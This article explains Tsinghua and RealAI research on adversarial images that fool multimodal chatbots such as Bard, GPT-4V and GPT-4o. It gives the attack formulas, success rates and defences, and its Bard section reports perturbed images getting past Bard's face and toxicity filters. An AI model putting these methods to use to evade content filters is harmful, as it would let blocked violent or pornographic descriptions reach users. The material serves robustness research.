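# Tsinghua and RealAI research on adversarial images against multimodal AI models

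## Adversarial images and the group's attack method up to mid-2023

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that an AI model misreads it while people see little or no change. Since 2023, a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing and its spin-off company RealAI has tested whether such images fool commercial multimodal models, which are large language models that take images as well as text. The best-known models tested are Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. The group's attack method grew out of six years of earlier work on image classifiers, simpler programs that assign a picture to one category from a fixed list.

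### Budgets, surrogates and transfer

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, usually between 0 and 255. An attacker may change any of these numbers by up to a limit called the perturbation budget, written ε. At ε = 16/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 104 to 136, and a value of 250 anything from 234 to 255, the maximum. The limit applies to each value separately (the ℓ∞ norm), so the attacker can change every value in the picture. The budget only approximates visibility, because the same change is easier to see on a plain wall than on grass.

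An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer chosen beforehand by the attacker. Both use the model's loss, a number that measures how far its output is from a given answer, and the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change each pixel value to raise the loss fastest.

Computing the gradient requires access to the model's inner workings. Attacks with that access are called white-box attacks, and they almost always work against an undefended classifier. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) reports success rates of 98 to 100% for repeated small steps along the gradient. Companies keep the inner workings of their commercial models private, so an outsider needs a black-box attack. One kind estimates the gradient from the model's replies, but needs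 a great many queries. The other kind relies on transfer, where the attacker builds the image on an open model, the surrogate, and then tries it on the closed one, the target model. This can work because different models trained on similar data for similar tasks learn similar boundaries between categories.

Multimodal models add a language model, but the first stage is the same. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, called the embedding, and a connecting layer converts it for use by the language model. The language model then writes its description from that input, without access to the pixels. If a small change to a photograph of a dog pushes the embedding towards that of a boat, the text will probably be about a boat, however capable the language model is. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* that a multimodal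 model can inherit the weakness of its encoder. An attacker can therefore use open encoders to develop adversarial images without having to attack the language model.

### The group and RealAI

The group's senior figures are Jun Zhu and Hang Su of Tsinghua's computer science department. Yinpeng Dong, the lead author on much of the work and now an assistant professor at Tsinghua, heard about adversarial images at a group meeting shortly before he began his doctorate there. In DeepTech深科技's *对话清华董胤蓬* (2026), an interview in Chinese, he says the work began in late 2016 or early 2017 and recalls that the group did not at first see it as a security matter. They were curious why networks that were supposed to work somewhat like human vision made mistakes that people did not. By his account, the group worked on theory and algorithms until 2020, then spent two years on physical-world tests of face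 recognition and self-driving cars before turning to large models.

RealAI (瑞莱智慧) is an AI security company. According to *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏”* (2026), a short profile in Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), the company, under its chief executive Tian Tian, runs adversarial tests on mainstream large models and supplies "guardrails" to keep their output within set rules. It therefore has a commercial interest in the subject.

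RealAI's connection to the research varies by paper. The 2017 momentum paper lists Tsinghua and Intel Labs China as affiliations, but not RealAI. The 2023 paper on the common weakness attack lists RealAI for three of its four authors, Yichi Zhang, Dong and Zhu, but not for its first author, Huanran Chen. The Bard paper lists Tsinghua and RealAI under all nine authors' names without showing who belongs to which. It is therefore accurate to attribute that paper as a whole to "Tsinghua and RealAI", but the listing does not show that every author was a RealAI employee.

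### The momentum method

Repeated small steps are excellent on the surrogate and poor elsewhere. Each step follows the current gradient greedily, and the image ends up fitted to the quirks of one model. Dong, Liao and their co-authors changed the rule so that each step follows a running total of past gradients:

g(t+1) = μ·g(t) + ∇J(x(t)) / ‖∇J(x(t))‖₁

x(t+1) = x(t) + α·sign(g(t+1))

x is the image, J the loss, μ the share of the old total that carries over, and α the step size, which equals the budget divided by the number of steps. With μ = 0, the method is the same as the plain iterative one. The running total smooths the path and carries the image past small bumps in the loss where the greedy method gets stuck.

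Momentum greatly improved transfer. Images built on the classifier Inception v3 fooled the related Inception v4 in 28.2% of cases with a single big step, 22.8% with plain iteration and 48.8% with momentum. Momentum helped much less against classifiers hardened by adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial inputs so that it resists them. The same images fooled the most resistant of three such models in only 7.8% of cases. Dong and colleagues improved transfer further by attacking an ensemble of surrogates, averaging their raw output scores before computing the gradient. An image that fools several models at once is more likely to exploit a weakness that other models share.

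The Tsinghua team, competing as TsAIL, used the momentum method to win both attack tracks of a 2017 contest, according to the organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). Dong and Zhu also co-wrote *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), which describes a network that cleans an image before it reaches the classifier. Their entry placed first among 107 teams in the defence track. DeepTech深科技 reports that Google, OpenAI and IBM have since listed the momentum method as a baseline algorithm.

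### The common weakness attack

Averaging several surrogates helps, but one easily fooled surrogate may dominate the average, or conflicts between surrogates may produce an image that works well on none of them. In 2023 Chen, Zhang, Dong and Zhu proposed the common weakness attack (CWA) to address these problems.

The group compares building an adversarial image that transfers to training a model. Training adjusts a model's weights on a limited set of examples in the hope that it will generalise to new ones. An attacker similarly adjusts an image's pixels on a limited set of surrogate models, hoping the image will work on new models. The surrogates correspond to training data, and failure to transfer is a kind of overfitting, so remedies for overfitting in training should also help images transfer.

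For the mathematics they turn the loss around, so that a low value means a successful attack. Take an image x and a model i. Let p be the nearest image at which that model's loss is at a local minimum, in other words the nearest spot where the attack on that particular model works best. Close to p the loss is roughly quadratic:

loss at x ≈ loss at p + ½ (x − p)ᵀ H (x − p)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves around p. There is no linear term because the slope at a minimum is zero. The second term is the price of being at x when the model would have preferred p, and the attacker wants it small on average over all models, including those never seen. Leaving out the factor of a half, the researchers bound that average by a product:

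E[(x − p)ᵀ H (x − p)] ≤ E[‖H‖] · E[‖x − p‖²]

E stands for the average over models and ‖·‖ for the size of a matrix or vector. The first factor measures how sharply the loss curves. If it curves gently, an image slightly away from a model's optimum is only slightly less effective against that model. The second factor is the squared distance between the image and each model's own optimum. Halving the curvature halves the product, while halving the distances cuts it to a quarter. An image that is close to the models' optima, where the loss is also flat, sits at what the researchers call a common weakness of the ensemble.

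The bound assumes that curvature and squared distance have zero covariance across models, so that sharply curved models are no further from x than the rest. Without this assumption, the average of the products may not equal the product of the averages. Suppose one model has a curvature of 1 and a squared distance of 1, and another has 3 for both. The true average is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, but the product of averages is 2 × 2 = 4, so the bound fails. If the sharply curved models are closer to x, the bound still holds but is looser. The quadratic form is also an approximation, good near the optimum and doubtful far from it. The theory is best taken as a reason to try the two steps below.

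To find a flat region, the group borrows sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique from ordinary model training. The algorithm first moves the image a short way to a point where the attack works less well, then computes its improvement from there. An image that still works after this move must lie in a flat region.

The closeness of the optima is harder to handle because their locations are unknown, so the researchers work with the gradients instead. Near an optimum p, the distance x − p is proportional to the gradient, scaled by the inverse of the curvature. At the ensemble's joint minimum, the surrogates' gradients cancel out, and it follows that the distances shrink as the gradients agree more. Rewarding raw agreement can make the gradients grow very large, so the researchers reward only agreement in direction, measured by cosine similarity. Their procedure, the cosine similarity encourager,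 does this without calculating the similarity explicitly. It takes a step on each surrogate in turn, with that surrogate's gradient scaled to length one. Because each step starts where the last one ended, the combined move contains an extra term that pushes towards images where the gradients line up.

In each round, CWA first shifts the image slightly, then updates it using each surrogate model in turn. The standard version also adds momentum. The main tests used ten rounds, with an initial shift of about 1 on the 0–255 pixel scale and a net change of about 3 per round. CWA requires twice the computation of the momentum method and took 1.8 seconds per image, compared with 0.8. It still outperformed the momentum method when the researchers halved its rounds to make the computation equal.

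### Tests on 31 classifiers

The main test used 1,000 images from the 2017 contest, a budget of 16/255 and six surrogates, two of them adversarially trained. The targets were 16 ordinary classifiers, 8 adversarially trained ones and 7 with some other defence, such as compressing or purifying the image. One experiment tested the parts of the method separately. Its success rates, averaged over each class of target, were as follows.

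| Method | 16 ordinary classifiers | 8 adversarially trained | 7 other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 70% | 30% | 89% |
| Momentum method | 82% | 37% | 87% |
| Flatness step only | 84% | 36% | 91% |
| Closeness step only | 90% | 74% | 91% |
| Both steps (CWA, without momentum) | 85% | 77% | 83% |

CWA doubled the momentum method's success rate against adversarially trained models, a gain of about 40 percentage points. The researchers write such gains with a percent sign, so they can be misread as relative gains. For example, they report that adding the closeness step to momentum raised the success rate against ViT-B/16, an ordinary classifier, by nearly 30%. The rate rose from 59% to about 90%, a gain of about 30 percentage points, or about half in relative terms.

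Nearly all of the improvement on the hardened models came from the closeness step. Flatness alone did no better there than momentum. Consistent with this, *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) cites work suggesting that flatness alone does not determine whether an image transfers. It also lists the link between transfer, flatness and closeness among several theoretical results on the subject. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) offers a possible reason. CWA computes one shove for the whole ensemble, and when the surrogates differ a lot, that shove does not find the worst nearby point for each of them. The paper's variant, Flat-CWA, computes a separate shove for each surrogate.

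CWA can also be combined with other attacks. The strongest combination was with the spectrum simulation attack, which varies the frequencies in the image during the search so that a few surrogates have the effect of many. This combination fooled most of the ordinary classifiers more than 99% of the time. Its success rate was 98.7% against the denoiser with which Dong and Zhu had won in 2017, compared with 76.2% for momentum, and 97.5% against DiffPure, which purifies images with a diffusion model. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, which developers mostly use to evaluate such defences, the rate against DiffPure fell to 33.2%, and CWA's average lead over earlier methods on adversarially trained models shrank to about 5 points.

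The choice of surrogates matters at least as much. When the researchers used only four ordinary ResNets, a single family of classifiers, the average success rate against the eight adversarially trained targets was 35% for momentum and 37% for CWA with momentum. The spectrum attack reached 49% on its own but only 45% with CWA. On ordinary classifiers, that combination still led or tied on 13 of 16, and the three exceptions were all vision transformers, whose design is quite unlike a ResNet's. The large gains in the main test therefore depended on including adversarially trained surrogates. CWA is very good at exploiting a surrogate that resembles the target, which plain averaging would drown out, but the researchers have to include such a surrogate.

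Researchers can look up which other models an open classifier resembles, but nobody outside the company knows which vision encoder a commercial multimodal model uses or whether its developers hardened it against attacks. In 2023 the group went on to try its attack on such a model, Bard.

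## September and October 2023: the tests on Bard, GPT-4V, Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot

### The choice of Bard

Bard began accepting images on 13 July 2023. *Bard's latest update* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023) described the feature as adding Google Lens, a visual search tool, to the chatbot, at first only in English. Two months later, Dong and colleagues chose Bard as a good example of a commercial multimodal model because it competed with ChatGPT and had recently gained an image feature.

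In his July 2026 interview with DeepTech深科技, almost three years after the tests, Dong recalled a broader motive. In 2023 many people were talking about emergent abilities, skills that appear once a model passes a certain size. The group wanted to know whether very large models also differed from small ones in their resistance to adversarial images. It had just finished the common weakness attack, and applying it directly to the chatbots took a few days. Dong says the group expected the result. Large models still relied on statistical learning, as smaller ones did, and he saw no reason why size alone should make them much more robust.

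### Two objectives

The common weakness attack is a search procedure, so the attacker must first decide what to search for. The study tried two objectives. The first, the image embedding attack, needs only vision encoders as surrogates:

maximise over x: Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x₀)‖₂², subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x₀ is the original image, x the altered one, and fᵢ(x) the embedding that surrogate i computes for x. The sum is the total squared distance between the new and original embeddings across all surrogates. The condition on the right is the perturbation budget. The attacker only needs to move the embedding far from the original and does not choose a particular wrong answer.

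The text description attack aims at a sentence chosen in advance:

maximise over x: Σᵢ Σₜ log Pᵢ(yₜ | x, p, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), subject to the same budget

The sentence consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, which are words or pieces of words, and p is the prompt. Pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i assigns to the next token, given the image, the prompt and the tokens so far. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum is highest when the surrogates are likely to produce the whole sentence. This attack needs complete open multimodal models as surrogates, such as MiniGPT-4, because a vision encoder alone cannot generate text.

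### Design and results

The group randomly chose 100 images from the NIPS17 set, the 2017 contest images it had used in its classifier tests. The perturbation budget was 16/255. The embedding attack used the vision encoders of three open models as surrogates: ViT-B/16, an image classifier; CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions; and BLIP-2, a multimodal model. The search combined the common weakness attack with the spectrum simulation attack, the strongest pairing in the classifier tests.

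Between 10 and 15 September 2023 the researchers gave the images to Bard and asked for descriptions. They counted an attack as successful only if the description got the main object wrong, not just its colour or the background. Slides for a later talk by Dong, *On the Trustworthiness of Multimodal Generative AIs*, include an example from the study in which the reply described a panda as lanterns or ornate shells.

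The group also tried its images on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu. The first version of the paper, dated 21 September, included those results. The researchers tested GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that reads images, on 13 October and added the result the next day. The paper later appeared at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

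The last two columns of the results table are calculated from the first two. The 95% interval is the range of underlying success rates that fit the observed count reasonably well.

| Target | Main object wrong | Declined to describe | 95% interval for the success rate | Wrong among answered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, unaltered images | 0% | 1% | 0–4% | 0 of 99 |
| Bard, embedding attack | 22% | 5% | 15–31% | 22 of 95 (23%) |
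| Bard, text description attack | 10% | 1% | 6–17% | 10 of 99 (10%) |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% | 36–55% | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% | 18–35% | 26 of 70 (37%) |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% | 78–91% | 86 of 100 (86%) |

Bard made no such mistakes on the unaltered images, so the alterations caused the 22 errors. All four products gave wrong descriptions of images that the group had built without any access to those products. A sample of 100 images is enough to show this.

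The intervals account only for chance in the choice of images. They leave out week-to-week changes to the products, randomness in the chatbots' replies, and judgement about whether a description is wrong. Vague replies are hard to judge. On one of Dong's slides, about later work, GPT-4V describes a picture as "an abstract or heavily processed photo" and names no object. That answer is useless to the person asking, but it doesn't clearly misidentify the main object.

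Later sources use different names for the models. The slides list the Bard result under "Google Gemini" and give its rejection rate as 1%, while the study reports 5%. The interviewer from DeepTech深科技 credits the team with being the first to break "GPT-4o" and "Gemini", but the corresponding models in the 2023 study were GPT-4V and Bard.

### Why the embedding attack did better

The embedding attack fooled Bard about twice as often as the text description attack. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do. The language model behind a commercial chatbot is usually much larger than the ones in open multimodal models, so an image fitted to a small language model is less likely to work on it. The embedding attack avoids this problem because its images only have to disturb the vision encoder.

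This is plausible, but the two attacks used different surrogate models and had different objectives, and either difference could explain some of the gap. Making a model produce one particular sentence is harder than just changing its output.

The researchers also compared one, two and three surrogates, and success rose as they added more. They used only 20 images, so each one changes the success rate by five percentage points. If an attack fooled the model on 4 of the 20, for example, the success rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 42%. The comparison supports the idea that adding surrogates helps, which the classifier tests had already made likely, but it gives hardly any idea of how much.

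### The trial in the common weakness paper

The group had run a similar trial on Bard for *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the common weakness attack. They compared the spectrum simulation attack alone, as a baseline, with a combination of the spectrum simulation and common weakness attacks. They used 100 random images from the NIPS17 set, the embedding objective and the encoders of ViT-B/16, CLIP and BLIP-2. They sorted Bard's failures into misdescription, "blindness" (Bard replies that it cannot see images) and refusal (for example, Bard replies that it cannot yet help with images of people).

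| Attack | Budget | Misdescription | Blindness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum simulation alone | 16/255 | 4% | 16% | 2% |
| With common weakness attack | 16/255 | 12% | 27% | 4% |
| Spectrum simulation alone | 32/255 | 20% | 36% | 1% |
| With common weakness attack | 32/255 | 28% | 38% | 4% |

At 16/255, the common weakness attack raised the number of misdescribed images from 4 to 12. Both attacks could change every pixel by up to the same amount, so the difference depends on the pattern of the noise and not just the amount. The counts are small, though, and the 95% intervals for the two rates, about 2 to 10% and 7 to 20%, overlap slightly.

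Doubling the budget had a larger effect than changing the method. With spectrum simulation alone, it raised misdescription from 4% to 20% and blindness from 16% to 36%. The rise in blindness suggests that the alterations caused much of it, but the table has no row for unaltered images to confirm this.

The combined attack succeeded on 12% of images in this trial and 22% in the Bard study, with the same budget and the same kind of surrogates. One reason may be that Bard gave no description of 31 images in this trial, compared with 5 in the later study. Among the images Bard described, the success rates were closer, at 12 of 69 (17%) and 22 of 95 (23%), and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The comparison shows how much a result against a commercial product can depend on the product's behaviour at the time.

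### Was Bard the most robust?

The attacks succeeded least often against Bard, and Dong and colleagues conclude that it was the most robust of the four products. The results support the conclusion that Bard was more robust than GPT-4V and ERNIE Bot, whose intervals lie entirely above Bard's, but not that it was more robust than Bing Chat. Bard and Bing Chat differ by four images in 100, and their intervals, 15 to 31% and 18 to 35%, overlap almost entirely.

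The comparison between the chatbots depends on how refusals are counted. Dividing the number of false descriptions by all 100 images measures how often an attacker who submits an image gets a false description back. This counts a refusal as a successful defence, so a chatbot that refused every image would score 0%. Dividing by only the answered images measures how often a description is wrong when the chatbot gives one, which is closer to measuring how well the underlying model withstands the attack. By this second measure, Bard scores 23% and Bing Chat 37%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. However, the 30 images that Bing Chat declined may have been unusually easy or hard, and some of the refusals may have had nothing to do with the attack.

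Bing Chat, which Microsoft renamed Copilot in November 2023, used OpenAI's GPT-4 for its image feature, according to Mehdi and Spataro (2023) in *Furthering our AI ambitions*. The attacks succeeded on 26% of images against Bing Chat and 45% against GPT-4V, but among the images each product answered, the rates were 37% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The group may therefore have tested much the same model twice, once inside a product that refused more often. Bard also combined a model with filters and other software, so the figures describe whole products as they stood in those weeks.

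These rates are also an unreliable measure of robustness, because the group built its images on three surrogate models (ViT-B/16, CLIP and BLIP-2) and sent them to every target. How well the images transfer depends partly on how closely a surrogate resembles the target's encoder, which is unknown. Bard's low rate could mean that its encoder was hard to fool, or only that it was unlike the three surrogates. ERNIE Bot's 86% could likewise reflect a close resemblance to one of them. An attacker with better surrogates might reverse the ranking.

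For the same reason, the study only partly answers the question Dong says the group started with. It shows that size had not removed the weakness, but leaves open whether size had reduced it. Rates of 22% and 45% are lower than those for most ordinary classifiers, which the same combination of attacks had fooled almost every time at this budget, but the tests were different. A classifier fails if it picks the wrong category from a fixed list of 1,000, including many breeds of dog, while a chatbot fails only if it gets the main object wrong. The classifier tests also included surrogates closely related to many of the targets.

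### Bard's face and toxicity filters

Bard had two filters that stopped it from describing certain images. One detected faces, and the other detected violent, bloody or pornographic content. The researchers tested whether adversarial images could get past these filters.

The face filter let through 4 to 8% of the altered face images at the smaller of two limits on how much an image could be altered. At the larger limit, it let through 7 to 38%, depending on the set of photographs.

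To test the toxicity filter, the group collected 100 images by hand and altered them. Of the altered versions, 36% passed (95% interval about 27 to 46%), and Bard then described content that the filter should have blocked. An alteration could also make the description inaccurate and therefore useless to the attacker, but Dong and colleagues point out that attacks on the description succeed fairly rarely, so some images pass the filter and are still described accurately. These results bear more directly on harm than a misnamed animal does, because the filters were meant to prevent particular kinds of output.

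### The authors' views on defence

Dong and colleagues call adversarial training arguably the most effective defence known, but doubt that it suits large models. It tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. It also often takes ten times as long as standard training, a serious obstacle for models that are already very expensive to train. Its protection is narrow, since a model that resists small changes to every pixel (the ℓ∞ limit used here) may still fail against larger changes concentrated in fewer pixels, which a limit on the total size of the change (ℓ2) allows.

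The researchers prefer defences that process the image before the model sees it, because a developer can add these without retraining the model. Their main candidate is purification, in which a generative model such as a diffusion model removes the perturbation.

Later work has weakened the case for purification. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reviews the results reported for DiffPure, the best-known purification method. Its developers reported that a classifier behind it kept 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Accuracy was about 46% in two later evaluations and 16.8% in another, in which the evaluators controlled the randomness in the diffusion process. Random noise makes it hard for an attacker to compute a useful gradient, so much of the apparent protection came from a poorly aimed attack. The lowest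 figure assumes an attacker who has full access and controls that randomness, which an outsider attacking a chatbot could not do. But the group's strongest attack, at the budget it used on Bard, had beaten DiffPure in the classifier tests without any such access.

The objections to adversarial training have held up only in part. Malik, Naseer and Khan's *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that adversarially training an ordinary multimodal model made it worse on both clean and adversarial images. The training worked when the model's vision encoder had already been adversarially trained on a very large set of images and captions. Building the model around such an encoder, even with no further adversarial training, gave much better captions under attack than earlier hardened encoders did. The objection about cost still applies, but mainly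 to the encoder, which developers can train once and reuse. Adversarially trained models also did better on the group's own published images than frontier models with extra reasoning time, according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025).

Malik and colleagues also found some support for the group's preference for preprocessing images. Making simple random changes to images before giving them to an unprotected model raised its performance under attack from near zero to roughly the level of the hardened models. The attacker in that test knew the model's weights but not what changes would be made to the image.

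## 2024 to 2026: the group's follow-up tests with more surrogates and newer models

The Bard study compared only one, two and three surrogates, too few to measure how much each extra one helps. A year later, in *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used up to 64 to test whether transfer keeps improving as an attacker adds surrogates, and how fast. All five authors list RealAI as an affiliation, and four had worked on the common weakness attack.

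### A rule for the number of surrogates

Their answer is a short formula:

success rate = α · log T + C

T is the number of surrogates, and α and C are constants that the researchers fit to their measurements. Because the formula uses the logarithm of T, each doubling of T adds the same number of percentage points.

The formula can hold only over a limited range, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. In an invented example, an attack succeeds on 20% of images with 4 surrogates and 30% with 8. Each doubling adds 10 points, so the formula predicts 60% at 64 surrogates, 100% at 1,024 and an impossible 110% at 2,048. When the researchers tried untargeted attacks, they cut the perturbation budget to 2/255 because at larger budgets the success rate soon reached 100% and the curve went flat.

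The main experiments used 100 images and a budget of 8/255, half that of the Bard study. Each attack targeted one of five wrong answers: cat, car, ship, deer or bird. For these targets, the mean squared error of the fit was between 0.0023 and 0.0040, with success rates on a scale from 0 to 1, so the fit was typically off by five or six percentage points. That is accurate enough to establish the trend, but not to predict the rate for a particular model. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they moved from classifiers to open multimodal models.

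Each doubling of the number of surrogates raises the success rate by the same amount but requires twice as much computing. The attack computes gradients on every surrogate in each round, so going from 4 surrogates to 64 takes 16 times as much computing per image for four such increases. This is probably manageable for an attacker who needs only a few images.

### Why plain averaging stalls

The logarithmic formula does not hold for the group's 2017 momentum method, which simply averages the surrogates. That method's success rate rose as the ensemble grew, but it stayed lower.

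Liu and colleagues blame conflicts between gradients. Suppose half the surrogates would be fooled more easily if a certain pixel became brighter, and the other half if it became darker. Their gradients cancel out and the pixel hardly changes, even if some combined change to many pixels would have fooled them all. A larger ensemble has more of these conflicts, so the attack loses much of the information that the extra surrogates could have added.

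The common weakness attack handles this better because it favours images where the surrogates' gradients agree. The logarithmic trend also appeared with SVRE, another method that reduces the variance between those gradients. For most of its experiments, the group used its 2023 combination of the common weakness attack and the spectrum simulation attack.

### What the theory assumes

The paper also gives a mathematical reason why more surrogates should help. As in the theory of the common weakness attack, a low loss means a successful attack. Let x* be the image with the lowest average loss over all the models the attacker might face, and x̂ the image with the lowest average loss over the T surrogates. The attacker wants x* but can only compute x̂.

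At x̂ the surrogates' average gradient is zero. Expanding that gradient around x* gives

x̂ − x* ≈ −H⁻¹ · g(x*)

where H is again the Hessian and g(x*) is the surrogates' average gradient at x*. Over the whole population the average gradient at x* is zero, so g(x*) differs from zero only because the attacker has a limited sample of models. By the central limit theorem, the average of T independent draws approaches its true value at a rate of 1/√T, and the distance between x̂ and x* shrinks at the same rate. The loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so the excess loss shrinks as the square of the distance, or 1/T. Going from 4 surrogates to 64 would cut the distance to a quarter and the excess loss to a sixteenth.

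This proof concerns the loss, so the logarithmic rule for the success rate is supported only by the measurements. The proof also implies that no number of surrogates can produce an image that does better on average than x*, which may itself fail against some models.

The proof assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from the same population as the target. Liu and colleagues concede that real surrogates do not meet this condition. Their 64 classifiers include eight RegNets, seven VGG models and five ResNets, and the models within each family are closely related. In addition, 62 of the 64 had their standard training on the same dataset, ImageNet-1K. The set therefore carries less information than 64 independent models would. A commercial vision encoder has probably learned from very different data, so it may not belong to the same population.

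### Purification under a larger ensemble

The group also tested the rule against defended classifiers, including adversarially trained ones and ones behind DiffPure. As the ensemble grew, the success rate against DiffPure rose by more than 30% (probably percentage points). In 2023 the group had favoured purification as a defence for large models, and DiffPure had stopped about two thirds of its adversarial images at 4/255. The new result, at 8/255, shows that an attacker can get more images past DiffPure by adding surrogates, without knowing anything about the diffusion model.

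None of the 64 surrogates had gone through adversarial training, whereas the large gains against hardened classifiers in 2023 had depended on hardened surrogates.

The way the perturbations look may explain why purification struggles. With few surrogates they look like noise, but as the ensemble grows they come to resemble the target. At the very large budget of 64/255, images built on all 64 classifiers show cat fur, tyres, ships' cargo, deer antlers and feathers. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack is finding features that many models share, instead of the quirks of a few. A diffusion model learns to remove noise and keep whatever looks like part of a natural picture, so it may well keep a faint patch of fur. The experiment does not test that explanation directly. The defended targets were also classifiers, so the results do not show how well purification would protect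 a commercial chatbot from a large ensemble.

### MultiTrust and the scoring of descriptions

When a multimodal model describes an image in words, somebody has to decide whether "a furry shape on a sofa" counts as a cat. The group had met this problem in a June 2024 benchmark, described in *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Four of the paper's thirteen authors list RealAI as an affiliation.

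MultiTrust has 32 tasks on truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. Two of them use adversarial images, 100 each, which the researchers made with a transfer attack. One task uses untargeted attacks and measures how often the model's caption is still accurate and how often the attack succeeds. The other uses targeted attacks and measures only how often they succeed. The researchers ran the benchmark on 21 multimodal models, 17 open and 4 proprietary.

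GPT-4V and Anthropic's Claude 3 did better overall on the benchmark than the open models, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to safety guardrails and alignment training. But they report that typical proprietary models were still vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Guardrails and alignment training mostly affect what a model will write, not what its vision encoder passes on.

For the scaling study, Liu and colleagues took over MultiTrust's way of scoring and added a looser one. Both give the model's description to GPT-4 as judge:

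- The strict test ("Metric 1") asks whether the description states that the target is present, and whether it mentions noise, low quality or signs of editing. The attack succeeds only if the target is there and the model noticed nothing odd.
- The mention test ("Metric 2") asks only whether the description mentions the target.

At 8/255 the mention test gave success rates about 10% higher than the strict test.

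### Results on commercial models

For commercial models the researchers changed the surrogates. They used 12 open versions of CLIP, because vision encoders of this kind are common in multimodal models. The objective changed too:

minimise over x: (1/T) Σⱼ d(fⱼ(x), fⱼ(x_target)), subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x_target is a picture of the chosen wrong answer, fⱼ(x) is the embedding that surrogate j computes for image x, and d measures the distance between embeddings, in practice based on the angle between them. Unlike the embedding attack on Bard, this one moves the image's embedding towards a chosen one, such as that of a cat photograph.

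Liu and colleagues first posted the paper on 25 November 2024 and had revised it twice by 29 June 2025. The figures below come from one of the revisions, since that version cites a paper from January 2025, though the tests may be older. They are success rates by the mention test. The first five columns are for a budget of 16/255, and the two columns of averages are calculated from the published rates.

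| Model | Cat | Car | Ship | Deer | Bird | Average at 16/255 | Average at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 52% | 91% | 89% | 97% | 86% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99% | 55% | 92% | 86% | 97% | 86% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 42% | 79% | 74% | 80% | 73% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 50% | 82% | 82% | 83% | 78% | 32% |
| Hunyuan-Vision (Tencent) | 95% | 53% | 90% | 88% | 95% | 84% | 47% |
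| Qwen-VL Plus (Alibaba) | 98% | 54% | 91% | 92% | 97% | 86% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 90B (open) | 88% | 48% | 87% | 87% | 86% | 79% | 38% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 88% | 49% | 87% | 77% | 87% | 78% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B (open) | 96% | 52% | 87% | 91% | 93% | 84% | 44% |

The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo when the target was a cat, ship or bird, but only about half the time when it was a car. Cars were the hardest target for every model, so the cause is probably the target rather than the models. The car photograph may have been a poor one to imitate, or the judge may have rejected descriptions that mentioned a truck or just a vehicle.

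The perturbation budget affects the attack's success rate more than the choice of model does. Halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 lowers the rate from 86% to 47% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 32% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. By the strict test at 8/255, the attack succeeded on more than 30% of images for most targets. This is lower than the headline rates but better evidence of a hidden attack, because the model detected the target without flagging anything wrong with the picture.

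It is less clear what the models are getting wrong at the larger budget. Liu and colleagues write that as the budget grows from 8/255 to 16/255 and beyond, the original picture's influence falls towards zero and the attack becomes a way of generating images. If faint cat features are visible in the altered photograph, a description that mentions a cat is partly right. The mention test still counts that description as a success, even if the model also names the original object. Showing the same images to people would reveal how many of the successes at 16/255 are adversarial in the usual sense.

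The abstract of another version of the paper gives an attack success rate above 80% for GPT-4o, which matches the average in the table. It also describes a clear ranking of models and "exceptional resilience" in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table only weakly supports this. At 16/255, Claude has the lowest rate for four of the five targets, but its average is still 73%, and at 8/255 Gemini does better. The revision that includes the table instead describes the open models Llama 3.2 and Pixtral Large as generally more robust than the rest, though at 16/255 they are level with Gemini and behind Claude.

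### Comparison with the 2023 rates

These results don't establish that commercial models have become easier to fool since 2023, when the success rates were 22% for Bard and 45% for GPT-4V. The budget of 16/255 is the same in both sets of tests, but almost everything else differs. Liu and colleagues make a similar comparison when they describe their success rate as 40% higher than that of previous attacks on commercial models, citing the Bard study.

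The new tests targeted different products from those tested in 2023, some of which had refused to answer. The attacker used 12 surrogates instead of 3, all of a type that commercial encoders may well resemble. The criterion for success also changed. In 2023, any wrong main object counted. In the new tests, the description had to mention a particular wrong object, which made success harder, but it could also mention the object actually shown, which made success easier. GPT-4 judged the descriptions, and it may interpret vague ones differently from a person.

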